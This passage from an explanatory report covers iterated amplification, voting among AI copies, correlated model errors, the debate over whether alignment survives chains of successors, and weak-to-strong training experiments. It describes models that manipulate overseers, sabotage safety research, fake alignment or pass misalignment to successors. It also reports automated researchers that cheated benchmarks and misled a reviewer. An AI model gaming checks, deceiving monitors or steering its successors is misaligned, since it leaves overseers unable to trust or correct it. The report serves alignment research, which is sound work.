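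He gives an extreme case in which this fails. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, an agent picks among them at random, and sound copies cannot tell good from bad, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. Real agents will fall somewhere between this and perfect recognition. Let *b* be the chance that a lone bad proposal wins against two sound copies. A group contains exactly one bad copy about 3*e* of the time, so it fails at a rate of about

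3*be* + 3*e*²

If the copies choose blindly, *b* is one third and the vote does not reduce failures. If *b* is 10%, the vote cuts failures to about 0.3*e*, but ten calls then raise them to 3*e*. To break even when *e* is small, the sound copies have to reject the lone bad proposal about 97% of the time. Developers could add a second layer, in which three groups of three vote on the groups' answers. If the copies recognize bad answers as well in the second layer as in the first, this cuts failures to 0.09*e*, just enough to offset the ten calls, but it uses nine copies in place of one.

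A bad copy is even harder to recognize if it is the most capable one. Christiano imagines drawing agents at random, with a small chance of getting a malicious superintelligence and a large chance of getting a friendly human. Two humans who deliberate with a superintelligence will probably reach the conclusion it wants. If it always determines the outcome, a group of three fails about three times as often as a single agent, because it has three chances of including the superintelligence. Voting therefore works better among agents at the same level of a chain than between levels, since copies of one model are more closely matched in capability than neighbours in the chain.

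Another difficulty arises when decisions depend on each other. Suppose three copies draft a contract together, each with its own plan. The group votes for one copy's definition on page 40, which makes sense only with a clause that copy plans to write on page 2,100. The group then depends on that copy, because only it knows the plan. If it fails on page 900, the other two cannot take over. Christiano's remedy is for the copies to agree on a shared record of the plan, complete enough for any of them to continue from it. They have to do this before anyone knows which copy will fail.

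### A million moves without an error

The clearest success for voting so far comes from a puzzle that avoids most of these difficulties. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that errs once in 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 mistakes.

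Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the arrangement of the discs, the previous move and the strategy to follow. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability *p* and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, an answer that needs a lead of *k* votes is right with probability

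1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a required lead of three votes, the system gets a move wrong about once in a billion times and solves the whole puzzle with a probability of about 99.9%. A majority vote of three would get about three moves in a million wrong. Requiring a lead of three rarely takes many more votes than that, because the system takes extra votes only when the first three disagree. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per move. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

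The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Under the given strategy, each step has exactly one correct move, so the system can compare votes by checking whether they match. The arrangement of the discs contains everything the next call needs, so no copy keeps a plan that the others can't see. All the votes come from the same model, so no voter has a capability advantage over the others. The researchers could also measure the error rate in advance on a random sample of moves, because they knew the right answers. They supplied the strategy themselves, so the experiment did not test the insight needed to devise a plan, which they distinguish from carrying one out.

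Small steps were also essential. Calls that each make one move will usually agree, but calls that each make 1,000 moves will seldom produce the same sequence, even if they are fairly accurate. The number of calls needed to get enough matches grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also had models divide a problem themselves and vote on both the division and the results. This method achieved a perfect score on multiplying two five-digit numbers. However, multiplication has one right answer, while there is no single right way to divide a legal or political question.

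Even in the disc puzzle, some errors were correlated. In an early check, two runs over 10,000 sampled moves never failed on the same move. But over the full million moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, mostly where the model had rambled or broken the required format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. The system therefore discarded very long or badly formatted replies instead of trying to salvage them, which removed many of the double errors.

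One move, number 10,241, took 18 votes. In the wrong replies that the researchers print, the model misread which end of a list showed the top of a peg, and so tried to put disc 13 on a peg whose top disc was number 2. These replies gave the same illegal move but different resulting arrangements, so they counted as separate answers and split the wrong vote, and the right answer won. If the model had made that misreading more than half the time and described the result consistently, more votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win. With *p* = 40%, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time.

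### Mistakes that the copies share

A failure rate of 1% can mean that an agent fails on every question 1% of the time, or that it always fails on 1% of questions. Voting repairs only the first kind of failure. In amplification, even a very small share of the second kind can grow with each round. Suppose the agent always gets one question in 10,000 wrong. A team that makes ten calls encounters such a question about 0.1% of the time, and the agent that imitates the team will then always fail on those larger questions. After two more rounds, about 10% of questions contain one of the original mistakes. Starting below the 3.5% threshold does not prevent this, because that threshold applies only to random failures.

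A reader of Christiano's proposal asked where random failures would come from, since one would expect an AI's failures to depend on what it is asked. Some randomness comes from the way language models pick each word. But copies of one model have the same gaps in their training, so they can make the same mistakes when given the same question. Developers could have different models vote, which would remove mistakes that only one of them makes. How much this helps depends on how often models from different developers make the same mistakes.

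*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models had different designs and came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors had nothing to do with each other. The researchers therefore calculate

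*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they agree completely. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Values were clearly higher in the more accurate groups, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the difference.

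Shared blind spots also affect how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 others without an answer key. Every judge was more generous to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's. When the same questions came with answer options, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%. When copies vote on one another's proposals, a bad proposal is therefore more likely to win if it rests on a mistake the voters would also make.

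These studies used questions with fixed options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) instead compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the three are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but they answered other questions, so the comparison may not be fair.

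How often voters fail together can depend heavily on the choice of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong, using the very hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The share ranges from 2% to 47% for the four pairs the paper illustrates. A developer who measured this first could pick voters that rarely fail together. The trend in the other studies suggests that such partners become harder to find as models improve, so the upper links of a chain would gain the least from a vote.

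All this evidence concerns wrong answers, but Christiano designed the vote to protect against copies that turn on the person they serve. Results on science questions can't be used to estimate how often several models would do that at once. Copies of a single model certainly would if someone found a message that turns one of them.

### Questions too simple to carry an attack

Christiano calls such a message an attack. It might be a clever argument that persuades an agent to sabotage the team. Ten copies that read the same argument will all be persuaded, so adding copies doesn't help. His answer, security amplification, is to prevent any copy from reading the whole argument. The team breaks each question into pieces and each piece into smaller ones, until every piece is too simple to contain an attack.

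To make this precise, he imagines a well-meaning person who invents questions at random, often by thinking of a large question and picking one of the smaller ones it leads to. If a question *Q* turns up with probability *μ*(*Q*), its complexity is

*k*(*Q*) = −log *μ*(*Q*)

A question that turns up once in 1,000 tries has a complexity of about ten bits. The scheme works if the simplest attack on a single agent is more complex than the simplest pieces the team can divide its questions into. Defeating the team then takes a more complex attack than defeating one member. A team of such teams should be harder still to attack.

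The pieces become simpler only if each reveals little about the question it came from. "Does clause 212 charge a fee?" could be part of thousands of larger questions, so it turns up fairly often by chance. Christiano estimates that a question divided into 16 pieces becomes simpler if each piece leaves out about five bits of information about the original.

Developers could look for simple attacks directly. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million in a year. Christiano thinks that people who were trying to find attacks would find them ten to 1,000 times as often as random questions would, which makes it feasible to test the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He would feel "pretty safe" if every question the agents asked would turn up at least once in 100 million tries, and "pretty unsafe" if some would turn up only once in 10³⁰. These are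 his intuitions about a careful human who knows the risks, but a language model may be much easier to attack.

The disc puzzle shows a version of this protection. Each call was given only one arrangement of discs, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest that such narrow assignments would make it easier to audit agents and harder for them to collude. But choosing a good move didn't require seeing the whole puzzle.

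Other tasks lose something when nobody sees the whole. Christiano's example is translation. A team in which no member may read an entire sentence will translate it worse than one person who knows both languages, because that person cannot explain everything she knows in small pieces. After enough rounds, the team may be reduced to looking words up in a dictionary. He accepts such losses as long as the team can still reason its way to any conclusion in the end, which he considers an open question. (It is also open whether a team behaves corrigibly just because every member does.)

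The client with the contract may lose help exactly where she needs it. An agent that reads only clause 212 cannot be misled by a forty-page argument that the contract is harmless, but it also cannot see that a definition on page 40 makes the clause harmful to her, unless someone higher up thinks to ask about the two together.

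## Whether alignment survives repeated steps

The client's team can harm her even if every member means well. Iterated amplification is safe only if good intentions last from the first team to the final one, and the usual argument that they will is by induction.

### The argument by induction

Mathematicians use induction to prove a statement about every whole number. They show that it holds for the first number, and that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. The corresponding argument for iterated amplification has three premises and a conclusion:

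- The first agent, A[0], is aligned.
- If A[*n*] is aligned, a person and many copies of A[*n*] together make an aligned team.
- If the team is aligned, the agent A[*n*+1] that learns to imitate it is aligned.
- Every agent in the series is therefore aligned, however capable it becomes.

The conclusion follows only if the premises hold exactly. If each agent is slightly less well aligned than the one before, the losses can add up over many steps. Similarly, in a queue of a thousand people, each a millimetre shorter than the person in front, the last person is about a metre shorter than the first.

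The first agent, A[0], only answers at random, so the claim that it is aligned is really a claim about the person. Eliezer Yudkowsky grants this claim for some people in his critique of the method, which the research institute MIRI published in 2018 with Christiano's replies. He would be fairly content to give Christiano enormous power, because he would expect to get it back.

Armstrong is less sure that a decent person is enough. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* he imagines himself as the human at a middle stage. He trusts his own decisions there, but not those of the people who will later work with more powerful agents. So he asks his agents which phrases would sway those people, and tests the phrases on himself. When developers distil him and his agents, they get a skilled manipulator, although he did what he thought was right.

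### Good parts in a system nobody understands

Yudkowsky focused on the premise about teams. He and Christiano agree that aligned parts do not automatically make an aligned whole. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules for arranging Chinese characters and produces answers that read like a fluent speaker's. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese although the man does not. If somebody outside asks in Chinese what to order for dinner, the man's own taste in food does not affect the answer. In the same way, the good intentions of a team's members might not affect the team's output.

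When Yudkowsky asked what a large team would look like in practice, Christiano described people who each live for one day and route work to one another's phone numbers. None of them understands the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing and not unfair.

In the MIRI exchange, Yudkowsky then asked whether a team could invent Hessian-free optimisation if its members started the day knowing only arithmetic and were clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. This technique trains neural networks using the curvature of the error, without writing out the Hessian, the enormous table of second derivatives that describes that curvature. People can picture a single second derivative as acceleration, but the technique has no such everyday likeness, so someone has to understand calculus to invent it or use it in a design. The only way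 Yudkowsky could see for the team to succeed was for its members to operate a machine whose thoughts they could not follow. Giving each member the right to depart from the rules would not help, because none of them could tell whether the technique was serving a good purpose or a bad one.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that good parts make a good whole. He thinks misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search for whatever scores highest on some measure and may find something harmful. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing one, and repeat. On this view, further questions may correct a team that carelessly misses the link between two clauses. But if a team looks for wording the client will approve, it is working against her, and further questions may only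 make it better at finding such wording.

But something has to make the team more capable than its members. A crude method is to generate a vast number of proposals, keep the ones the members like best, vary them and repeat. Yudkowsky expects any search much cleverer than the members to find ways of exploiting them, since people "are not secure systems". Christiano agrees that a team which relies on such a search still faces the problem it started with. Their remaining disagreement is about whether people can avoid the search by dividing hard thinking into small, honest pieces. Christiano proposed to settle this with experiments on simple tasks where they expected different results. Some thinking is clearly hard to divide, because each step depends on the last and a worker with one day to live can leave her successor only a short note about what she has understood.

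Yudkowsky's second example has no outside score to measure progress. Suppose a network plays Go slightly better the longer it runs. Developers train another network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 rounds of computation, let it run for 200 more, and repeat the process. If the original network's judgement improves only up to a point, there is no check on whether the later networks' play is still improving. AlphaGo avoids this problem because the rules of Go determine who has won. Christiano accepts that amplification can do no better than a person who thinks for as long as she likes. More repetitions would not help if people who work in short stretches could never reach good enough answers, but he expects that they eventually can.

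### Imperfect copies

The premise about distillation would hold if training could produce an exact copy. An agent that behaved exactly like a good person would be as good as that person, and Yudkowsky finds this the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach. Training by reward doesn't guarantee this. Suppose developers reward an AI for writing programs that solve a Rubik's Cube in few moves. They can test a program on thousands of cubes, but they have no simple test for whether it also does something else, such as varying the computer's memory activity to send out mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can easily check and reward X, but they want a program made for X and nothing else.

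How quickly the protection disappears as copies become less exact depends on how they differ from the original. A copy of Christiano that was five IQ points less clever but otherwise identical would be very unlikely to hide a phone signal in a puzzle solver. But if the only guarantee is that people cannot tell a copy from a human, the copy could do anything its judges cannot detect. A small average difference between the copy's outputs and the person's also provides little assurance if a clever agent chooses where the differences occur. An error rate for distillation, such as the *δ* that sets the floor for voting, is therefore little evidence of alignment unless developers also know what kind of errors it includes.

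Exact imitation is also difficult. Yudkowsky points out that a program would need more skill to convince a scholar that it was the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than to beat Shusaku. People are far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pen and paper. An AI able to copy people exactly would have to be extremely powerful, and developers would need to trust it before they could begin.

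They might try to catch a dishonest imitator by comparing its predictions with what real people do. Yudkowsky worked out how long this could take. Suppose the imitator moves one millionth of its probability from honest messages to harmful ones. It then gives each honest message 0.999999 times the probability that a faithful imitator would. After *N* comparisons, the odds that it is the faithful one have changed by a factor of

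0.999999^*N* ≈ e^(−*N*/1,000,000)

A million comparisons reduce the odds by a factor of about 2.7, and reducing them by a factor of 1,000 takes about seven million. If each comparison takes a person a day of thought, that is about 19,000 years. Meanwhile, if a team's work includes a billion messages that would do harm if altered, the imitator gets about 1,000 harmful ones through. Christiano believed that better mathematics could reduce the comparisons needed to a small, fixed number for each bad imitator.

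Christiano does not rely on exact imitation. He wrote in the MIRI exchange that he expects the copies to "mess up all over the place", and wants to ensure only that they fail like a less able agent rather than a hostile one. This requires an overseer that is more capable than the agent and can see how the agent reaches its answers. The agent might share its internal values with a second model that explains its reasoning, so that the overseer can ask why the cube program uses the memory as it does. The overseer would also search for situations where the agent would behave badly. Christiano regards both tasks as hard, and would largely accept that he was "doomed" if someone persuaded him that either was impossible.

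In this plan, the amplified team oversees the agent it trains. Distillation is safe only if amplification has already produced a team that is aligned, more capable than the agent and able to follow the agent's reasoning. The induction must therefore preserve all three properties at every step. If the team is no longer more capable than the agent because some kind of work is hard to divide, it also loses its ability to check the agent.

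### Aligned for which tasks?

Armstrong thinks the phrase "preserving alignment" hides a change of subject. A spam filter serves people well as long as it can't influence who sends and receives messages. Given that power, the same filter might discourage people from writing to one another, since a quiet inbox contains no spam. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* he writes *T*[*n*] for the tasks that agent A[*n*] performs and *P*[*n*] for the policies it can choose among. He accepts that some process could probably guarantee the following:

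If A[*n*] is aligned on *T*[*n*] using *P*[*n*], then A[*n*+1] is aligned on *T*[*n*] using *P*[*n*].

Developers build A[*n*+1] to give it harder tasks, *T*[*n*+1], and more options, *P*[*n*+1]. Good behaviour on the old tasks is weak evidence of good behaviour on the new ones, so developers have to establish alignment again at each step.

A fault can be present from the start but matter only later. Suppose an AI does not care how much electricity it uses, and each successor uses ten times as much as its predecessor. The first AI uses one watt. The tenth successor uses 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Its attitude to electricity is the same as the first AI's, so a test that compared each AI's attitude with its predecessor's would show no difference at any step.

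Small tasks do not remove the problem, because judging whether a task is harmless often requires knowing the wider situation. For example, an AI driving someone to an important meeting may have to decide whether it can run over a pigeon, and the answer depends on whether the bird is one of thousands in the city or the last male of its species. Sending every agent the full context would undo the division of work that the method depends on. It would also again allow the long, persuasive arguments that Christiano's narrow questions are meant to keep out.

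When Armstrong put the objection to him, Christiano gave a stronger definition. An aligned agent takes no unaligned actions, and when it judges more capable agents, including their ability to preserve alignment, it does so in a way that preserves alignment. Armstrong agreed that this property would pass from step to step, but found it much harder to believe that people could give it to the first agent. He suspects that any definition of alignment will disappoint. It may fail to carry over, it may be too narrow to make a powerful AI good, or it may carry over only because it already contains everything people value, in which case the induction adds nothing. He allows that a definition might succeed, but expects that one or two steps would then have been enough.

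Developers also have to check each new agent, and Armstrong argues that if the check is imperfect, agents are gradually optimised to pass it. If the person asks several copies for a plan and stops the others as soon as one produces a plan she likes, distillation favours whatever wins her approval fastest. After a few more rounds, Armstrong expects agents that are extremely good at manipulating her, though nobody intended to build one. Looking for corrupted agents has a similar effect, since it favours those that appear uncorrupted, and a corrupt agent may look "more saintly than the saints". This directly challenges Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, because an ordinary working habit has introduced the kind of optimisation pressure that Christiano wants to keep out.

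Armstrong says that without a clear account of where the process should end, its steps amount to a random walk through the space of possible minds. His own example describes something worse, because random errors would partly cancel, while selection for approval pushes in the same direction every time.

### Whether small errors correct themselves

Both pictures assume that nothing corrects an agent that drifts from alignment. Christiano hopes that corrigibility will. A corrigible agent wants to help its overseers find its mistakes, so an agent that is slightly less corrigible than it should be will still help them notice and correct the difference. A corrigible agent can also ask people what they want when it is unsure, which might make many steps useful without anyone having to write down everything people value.

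A ball in a bowl behaves in this way. After a small push it rolls back to the centre, but a hard enough push sends it over the rim. Suppose each step removes 20% of the error it inherits and adds a random error with a typical size of one unit. The total then settles at a typical size of

1 / √(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 1.7 units

however long the chain. If the rim is five units from the centre, the error has to reach three times its typical size to escape, which it does at about 0.3% of steps when the errors follow a normal distribution. This is unlikely in a chain of ten steps and likely in one of a thousand. Without the 20% correction, the typical error would reach the rim after 25 steps. Correction thus lets a chain be much longer, but not endless, and a designer would have to know where the rim is.

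It is uncertain whether later steps would correct small departures from corrigibility, as Christiano hoped. A commenter who defended this hope in the discussion of *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* said it requires the person at the start to want to keep the user in control. A religious fanatic who used the method to spread his faith would train agents to spread it too. Armstrong replied that he had repeatedly tried to make a strong form of corrigibility work and had run into what looked like fundamental problems. He added that corrigibility does not resolve contradictions in what people want, though Christiano did not see why these would be an obstacle.

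Yudkowsky questions whether corrigibility has a simple core that developers could find by selecting agents that seem corrigible over a short range of ability. An agent that welcomes correction from people who understand it may treat them differently once it can predict what they will say and knows that they are wrong. Correction also depends on someone noticing the error, so it works best among the least capable agents in the chain, whose actions people can still judge, and may weaken as agents become more capable.

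### Handing the work to AI successors

Developers could aim to show only that AI systems would maintain alignment at least as well as human overseers would, which is a weaker claim than the induction's conclusion that alignment lasts indefinitely. Human overseers leak secrets, make mistakes, grow tired of alarms and run out of time. If AI agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each worth four hours of human work, they do about 20 years of one person's work every day. A researcher who signs off the results can read almost none of them, so keeping her in that role adds very little protection.

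On this view, handing work over to an AI system is safer once it is both more capable and more trustworthy than the people it would replace. Developers can test capability fairly directly. For example, they could remove two years of safety research from a model's training data and see whether it can rediscover the results. Trustworthiness is harder to test because developers can't see how a system behaves over several years of work until they have given it that work.

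The suggested workaround is a smaller induction. Developers make sure that the first system behaves well in short tests and is not just pretending. That system then builds and tests a successor that can work reliably for slightly longer. If each successor doubles the length of work, four successors extend it from three months to four years. The agents have to go wrong independently. Otherwise, one persuasive philosophical argument could convert them all, whereas a human overseer might have noticed something odd spreading. Even if all this succeeds, the conclusion is only relative to human control, so alignment may still decay as fast as it would have with people in charge.

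Yudkowsky compared this plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140, until those at the bottom are "genuinely in charge" of a government. Defenders answer that each agent only has to create a trustworthy successor, not control it afterwards. But Yudkowsky's main objection is to the start of the chain, where people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones will reward the arguments they like and so train a system to be good at producing those. Developers might instead train a system to imitate how careful researchers change their minds in response to new evidence. This avoids rewarding particular conclusions, although somebody still has to judge which changes of mind were reasonable.

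It also leaves the possibility that a model is only pretending to be aligned. If developers detect signs that a model is scheming and train it until the signs vanish, they may have removed the scheming or only the signs. Evan Hubinger describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but he thinks developers could end up knowing that a model is misaligned without having a good way to fix it. He is particularly worried about models that sabotage safety research. A misaligned model that helps to train its successor could align the successor with its own aims and leave any bid for power to that more capable system, in which case induction would preserve misalignment just as well as it preserves alignment.

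Hubinger also expects the gap between each model and its successor to widen, because he thinks capability is growing exponentially. But whether the gaps are growing depends on the scale used. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, while scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests, have risen roughly linearly. Designers of chains need a scale on which equal gaps carry equal risk. Ratings like Elo come close, because a given difference always means the same chance of winning, but the usual ones measure skill at answering questions rather than at oversight.

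### One generation aligning the next

In most of their experiments with automated researchers, Chen and colleagues had a strong model repair much weaker ones. In one further experiment, they had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5 (ECI score 156), align a slightly stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 (158). The early version had been trained on some examples relevant to alignment but had not received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

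This is a case of a slightly weaker model doing most of the work of aligning a slightly stronger one, and it is evidence that current systems can manage at least a single small step. The score came from Petri, an automated tool that puts models in simulated situations and looks for bad behaviour. Sonnet 5 was optimising that same score, so the 65% partly measures how good it was at raising the score itself. To limit this, Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made one of the ten faults significantly worse while repairing others, or that made the model more likely to suspect a test or to refuse harmless requests.

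Their main experiments offer better evidence on whether checks become targets, because they kept one benchmark hidden. For each fault, the automated researchers tried to improve results on three to five public benchmarks at once, and a method that left any of them unimproved scored zero. The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved results on the hidden benchmark. When the researchers optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. A varied set of checks can apparently be used throughout one search without becoming a target, at least when the searching agent makes little effort to cheat.

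Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result. The reviewer that confirmed the cheating was Opus 4.8, the same model that powered these automated researchers, so the count may leave out cheating that the model doesn't recognise.

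The study did not test the rest of the induction. Showing that alignment passes along a chain would require the newly aligned Opus 4.8 to align a stronger model as well as Sonnet 5 aligned Opus 4.8. The 65% and 72% figures compare two ways of training the same model and do not measure how much of Sonnet 5's alignment Opus 4.8 inherited. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which developers would probably do before using the model as an overseer.

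Later steps may also be harder than this one. Some faults, unlike the ten in the study, may first appear in a more capable model, when no benchmark for them exists. Others may appear only in work that lasts for days, which would make each experiment slow, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability. Jan Leike said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that "we're still doing alignment 'on easy mode'" because models are not yet really superhuman. *Alignment is not solved* describes the harder situation as trying to improve the score on a test that researchers can't see and don't fully trust. It reports little progress on difficult tasks without clear-cut answers, despite research that took up much of 2025.

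Suppose, generously, that every step is equally hard. Someone who begins with no idea of the success rate, and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, can use a rule that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Laplace. After *s* successes and no failures, the chance that the next *m* steps all succeed is

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *m* + 1)

Before any trial, the chance that the next ten trials all succeed is 9%. It rises to 17% after one success, 52% after ten, and 91% after a hundred. The ten repaired faults do not count as ten successes here, because the same model made each repair separately and no repaired model went on to repair another.

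## Experiments in which weaker models train stronger ones in stages

In some experiments, a model that has learned from a weaker one goes on to train a stronger one. These chains have been run from end to end, whereas the chains of overseers have only been calculated. The experimental chains are short, and most pass on a skill, such as solving chess puzzles, rather than alignment.

### A teacher, a student and a ceiling

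*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) set out the usual design for weak-to-strong training. A small language model takes the place of the human supervisor. The researchers train this teacher on correct answers to some task, then have it answer new questions. Its answers, including the wrong ones, become the training labels for a much larger model, the student. The researchers also train a second copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best they could expect from the student.

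They summarise the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%. The student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 100%.

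The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the teacher was only slightly smaller, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer, which is the job of a reward model. This result is the most worrying for chains meant to carry people's wishes, because this task depends most directly on what people want.

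A student can have a positive PGR even if training made it worse. If the large model in the example could already answer 75% of the questions before training, the weak labels lowered its accuracy, but its PGR is still 50%. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts weak-to-strong training as a success only if the student also does better than it did before training.

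### Why a student can outdo its teacher

A student that learned to reproduce its teacher's labels exactly would be only as good as its teacher. Burns and colleagues expected the student to do better because a large model has already learned a great deal from its training text, and the labels may only need to bring that knowledge out. Similarly, if a client marks fifty clauses as fair or unfair and gets ten wrong, a good lawyer can still work out that she wants them sorted by fairness, and can sort them better than she did.

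The student must also avoid learning the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited labels, it would eventually learn all of them and its PGR would fall to zero. Burns and colleagues saw this begin even in short training runs. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the labels. On the language questions, stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

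Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging for wide capability gaps, but it may not carry over to human teachers. Language models learn from human writing, so human mistakes may be easy for a very capable model to predict and therefore to copy. The models in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting smaller models.

Developers can also encourage a student to disagree with its teacher. Burns and colleagues rewarded students for confidence in their own answers, even when those contradicted the teacher's labels. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works if the student has understood the task and knows more than its teacher. If the student has misunderstood what the client wants, the method would make it more likely to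 ignore her corrections.

A theorem that Charikar and colleagues proved in 2024, one of several related results that Somerstep and colleagues discuss, connects the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher. Suppose the student can choose from a set of possible rules that includes the right one, and that any blend of two rules in the set is also in the set. If it chooses the rule closest to the teacher's labels, then

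student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

where all three are average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. If the student can match the teacher exactly, the disagreement is zero and it gains nothing. Under these assumptions, then, a chain makes progress only at links where the student cannot fully copy its teacher.

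### One large step or three small ones

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping by placing two models of intermediate size between the first teacher and the final student. Each model labelled training data for the next larger one, so there were three rounds of training.

Bootstrapping clearly helped on chess puzzles, especially for the largest students. When a small teacher trained students directly, accuracy eventually stopped rising with student size, but it kept rising when intermediate models were used. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language questions and none on predicting human preferences. The researchers point out that chess was the only one of the three tasks where students recovered a smaller share of the gap as the gap widened. They concluded that bootstrapping is worth investigating but that its simple form will not be enough to align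 models much smarter than their supervisors.

A made-up example shows how much step size can matter. Suppose four models of increasing size would reach 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% accuracy if trained on correct answers. Only the first is trained that way, and each of the others learns from the model before it. If each small step recovers 40% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's ceiling, the three students reach 28%, 41% and 56%. If a single large step recovers only 10% of the gap, training the largest model directly from the smallest brings it to 26%.

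The same arithmetic makes the result on human preferences harder to explain. If every step recovered 10% of its gap, the chain would still bring the largest model to 31%, compared with 26% for direct training, so bootstrapping should have helped a little. It did not, possibly because a teacher trained on weak labels is worse than other teachers of equal accuracy, a difference the arithmetic ignores. Students fail to pick up many of the first teacher's mistakes, but any mistake the second teacher inherited is one that a student has already learned, so the next student can probably learn it too.

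### Talking like a pirate

Somerstep and colleagues had four small models answer questions in the style of a pirate, then used the answers to teach that style to larger OpenAI models. They wanted the chain to pass on the style but not the small models' factual mistakes. For example, one small model said in character that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, though the actor was Paul Newman.

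In their chain, a small model trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o mini. A third model, GPT-4o, graded the final student's answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style. The researchers compared the chain with a method they call refinement. They show the strong model some of the weak answers as examples, let it infer what the examples have in common, and have it answer the remaining questions itself. They then train the strong model on its own answers. These are the average grades on 100 questions designed to catch common misconceptions:

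| First teacher | Chain: content | Chain: style | Refinement: content | Refinement: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.8 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.3 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.1 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 2.9 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 5.7 |

The chain passed on the style well from three of the four teachers, but it also passed on a great deal of bad content. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that the intermediate model partly protected against the loss of accuracy but still allowed too much corruption of the strong model. GPT-4o mini could have answered many of these questions better before this training.

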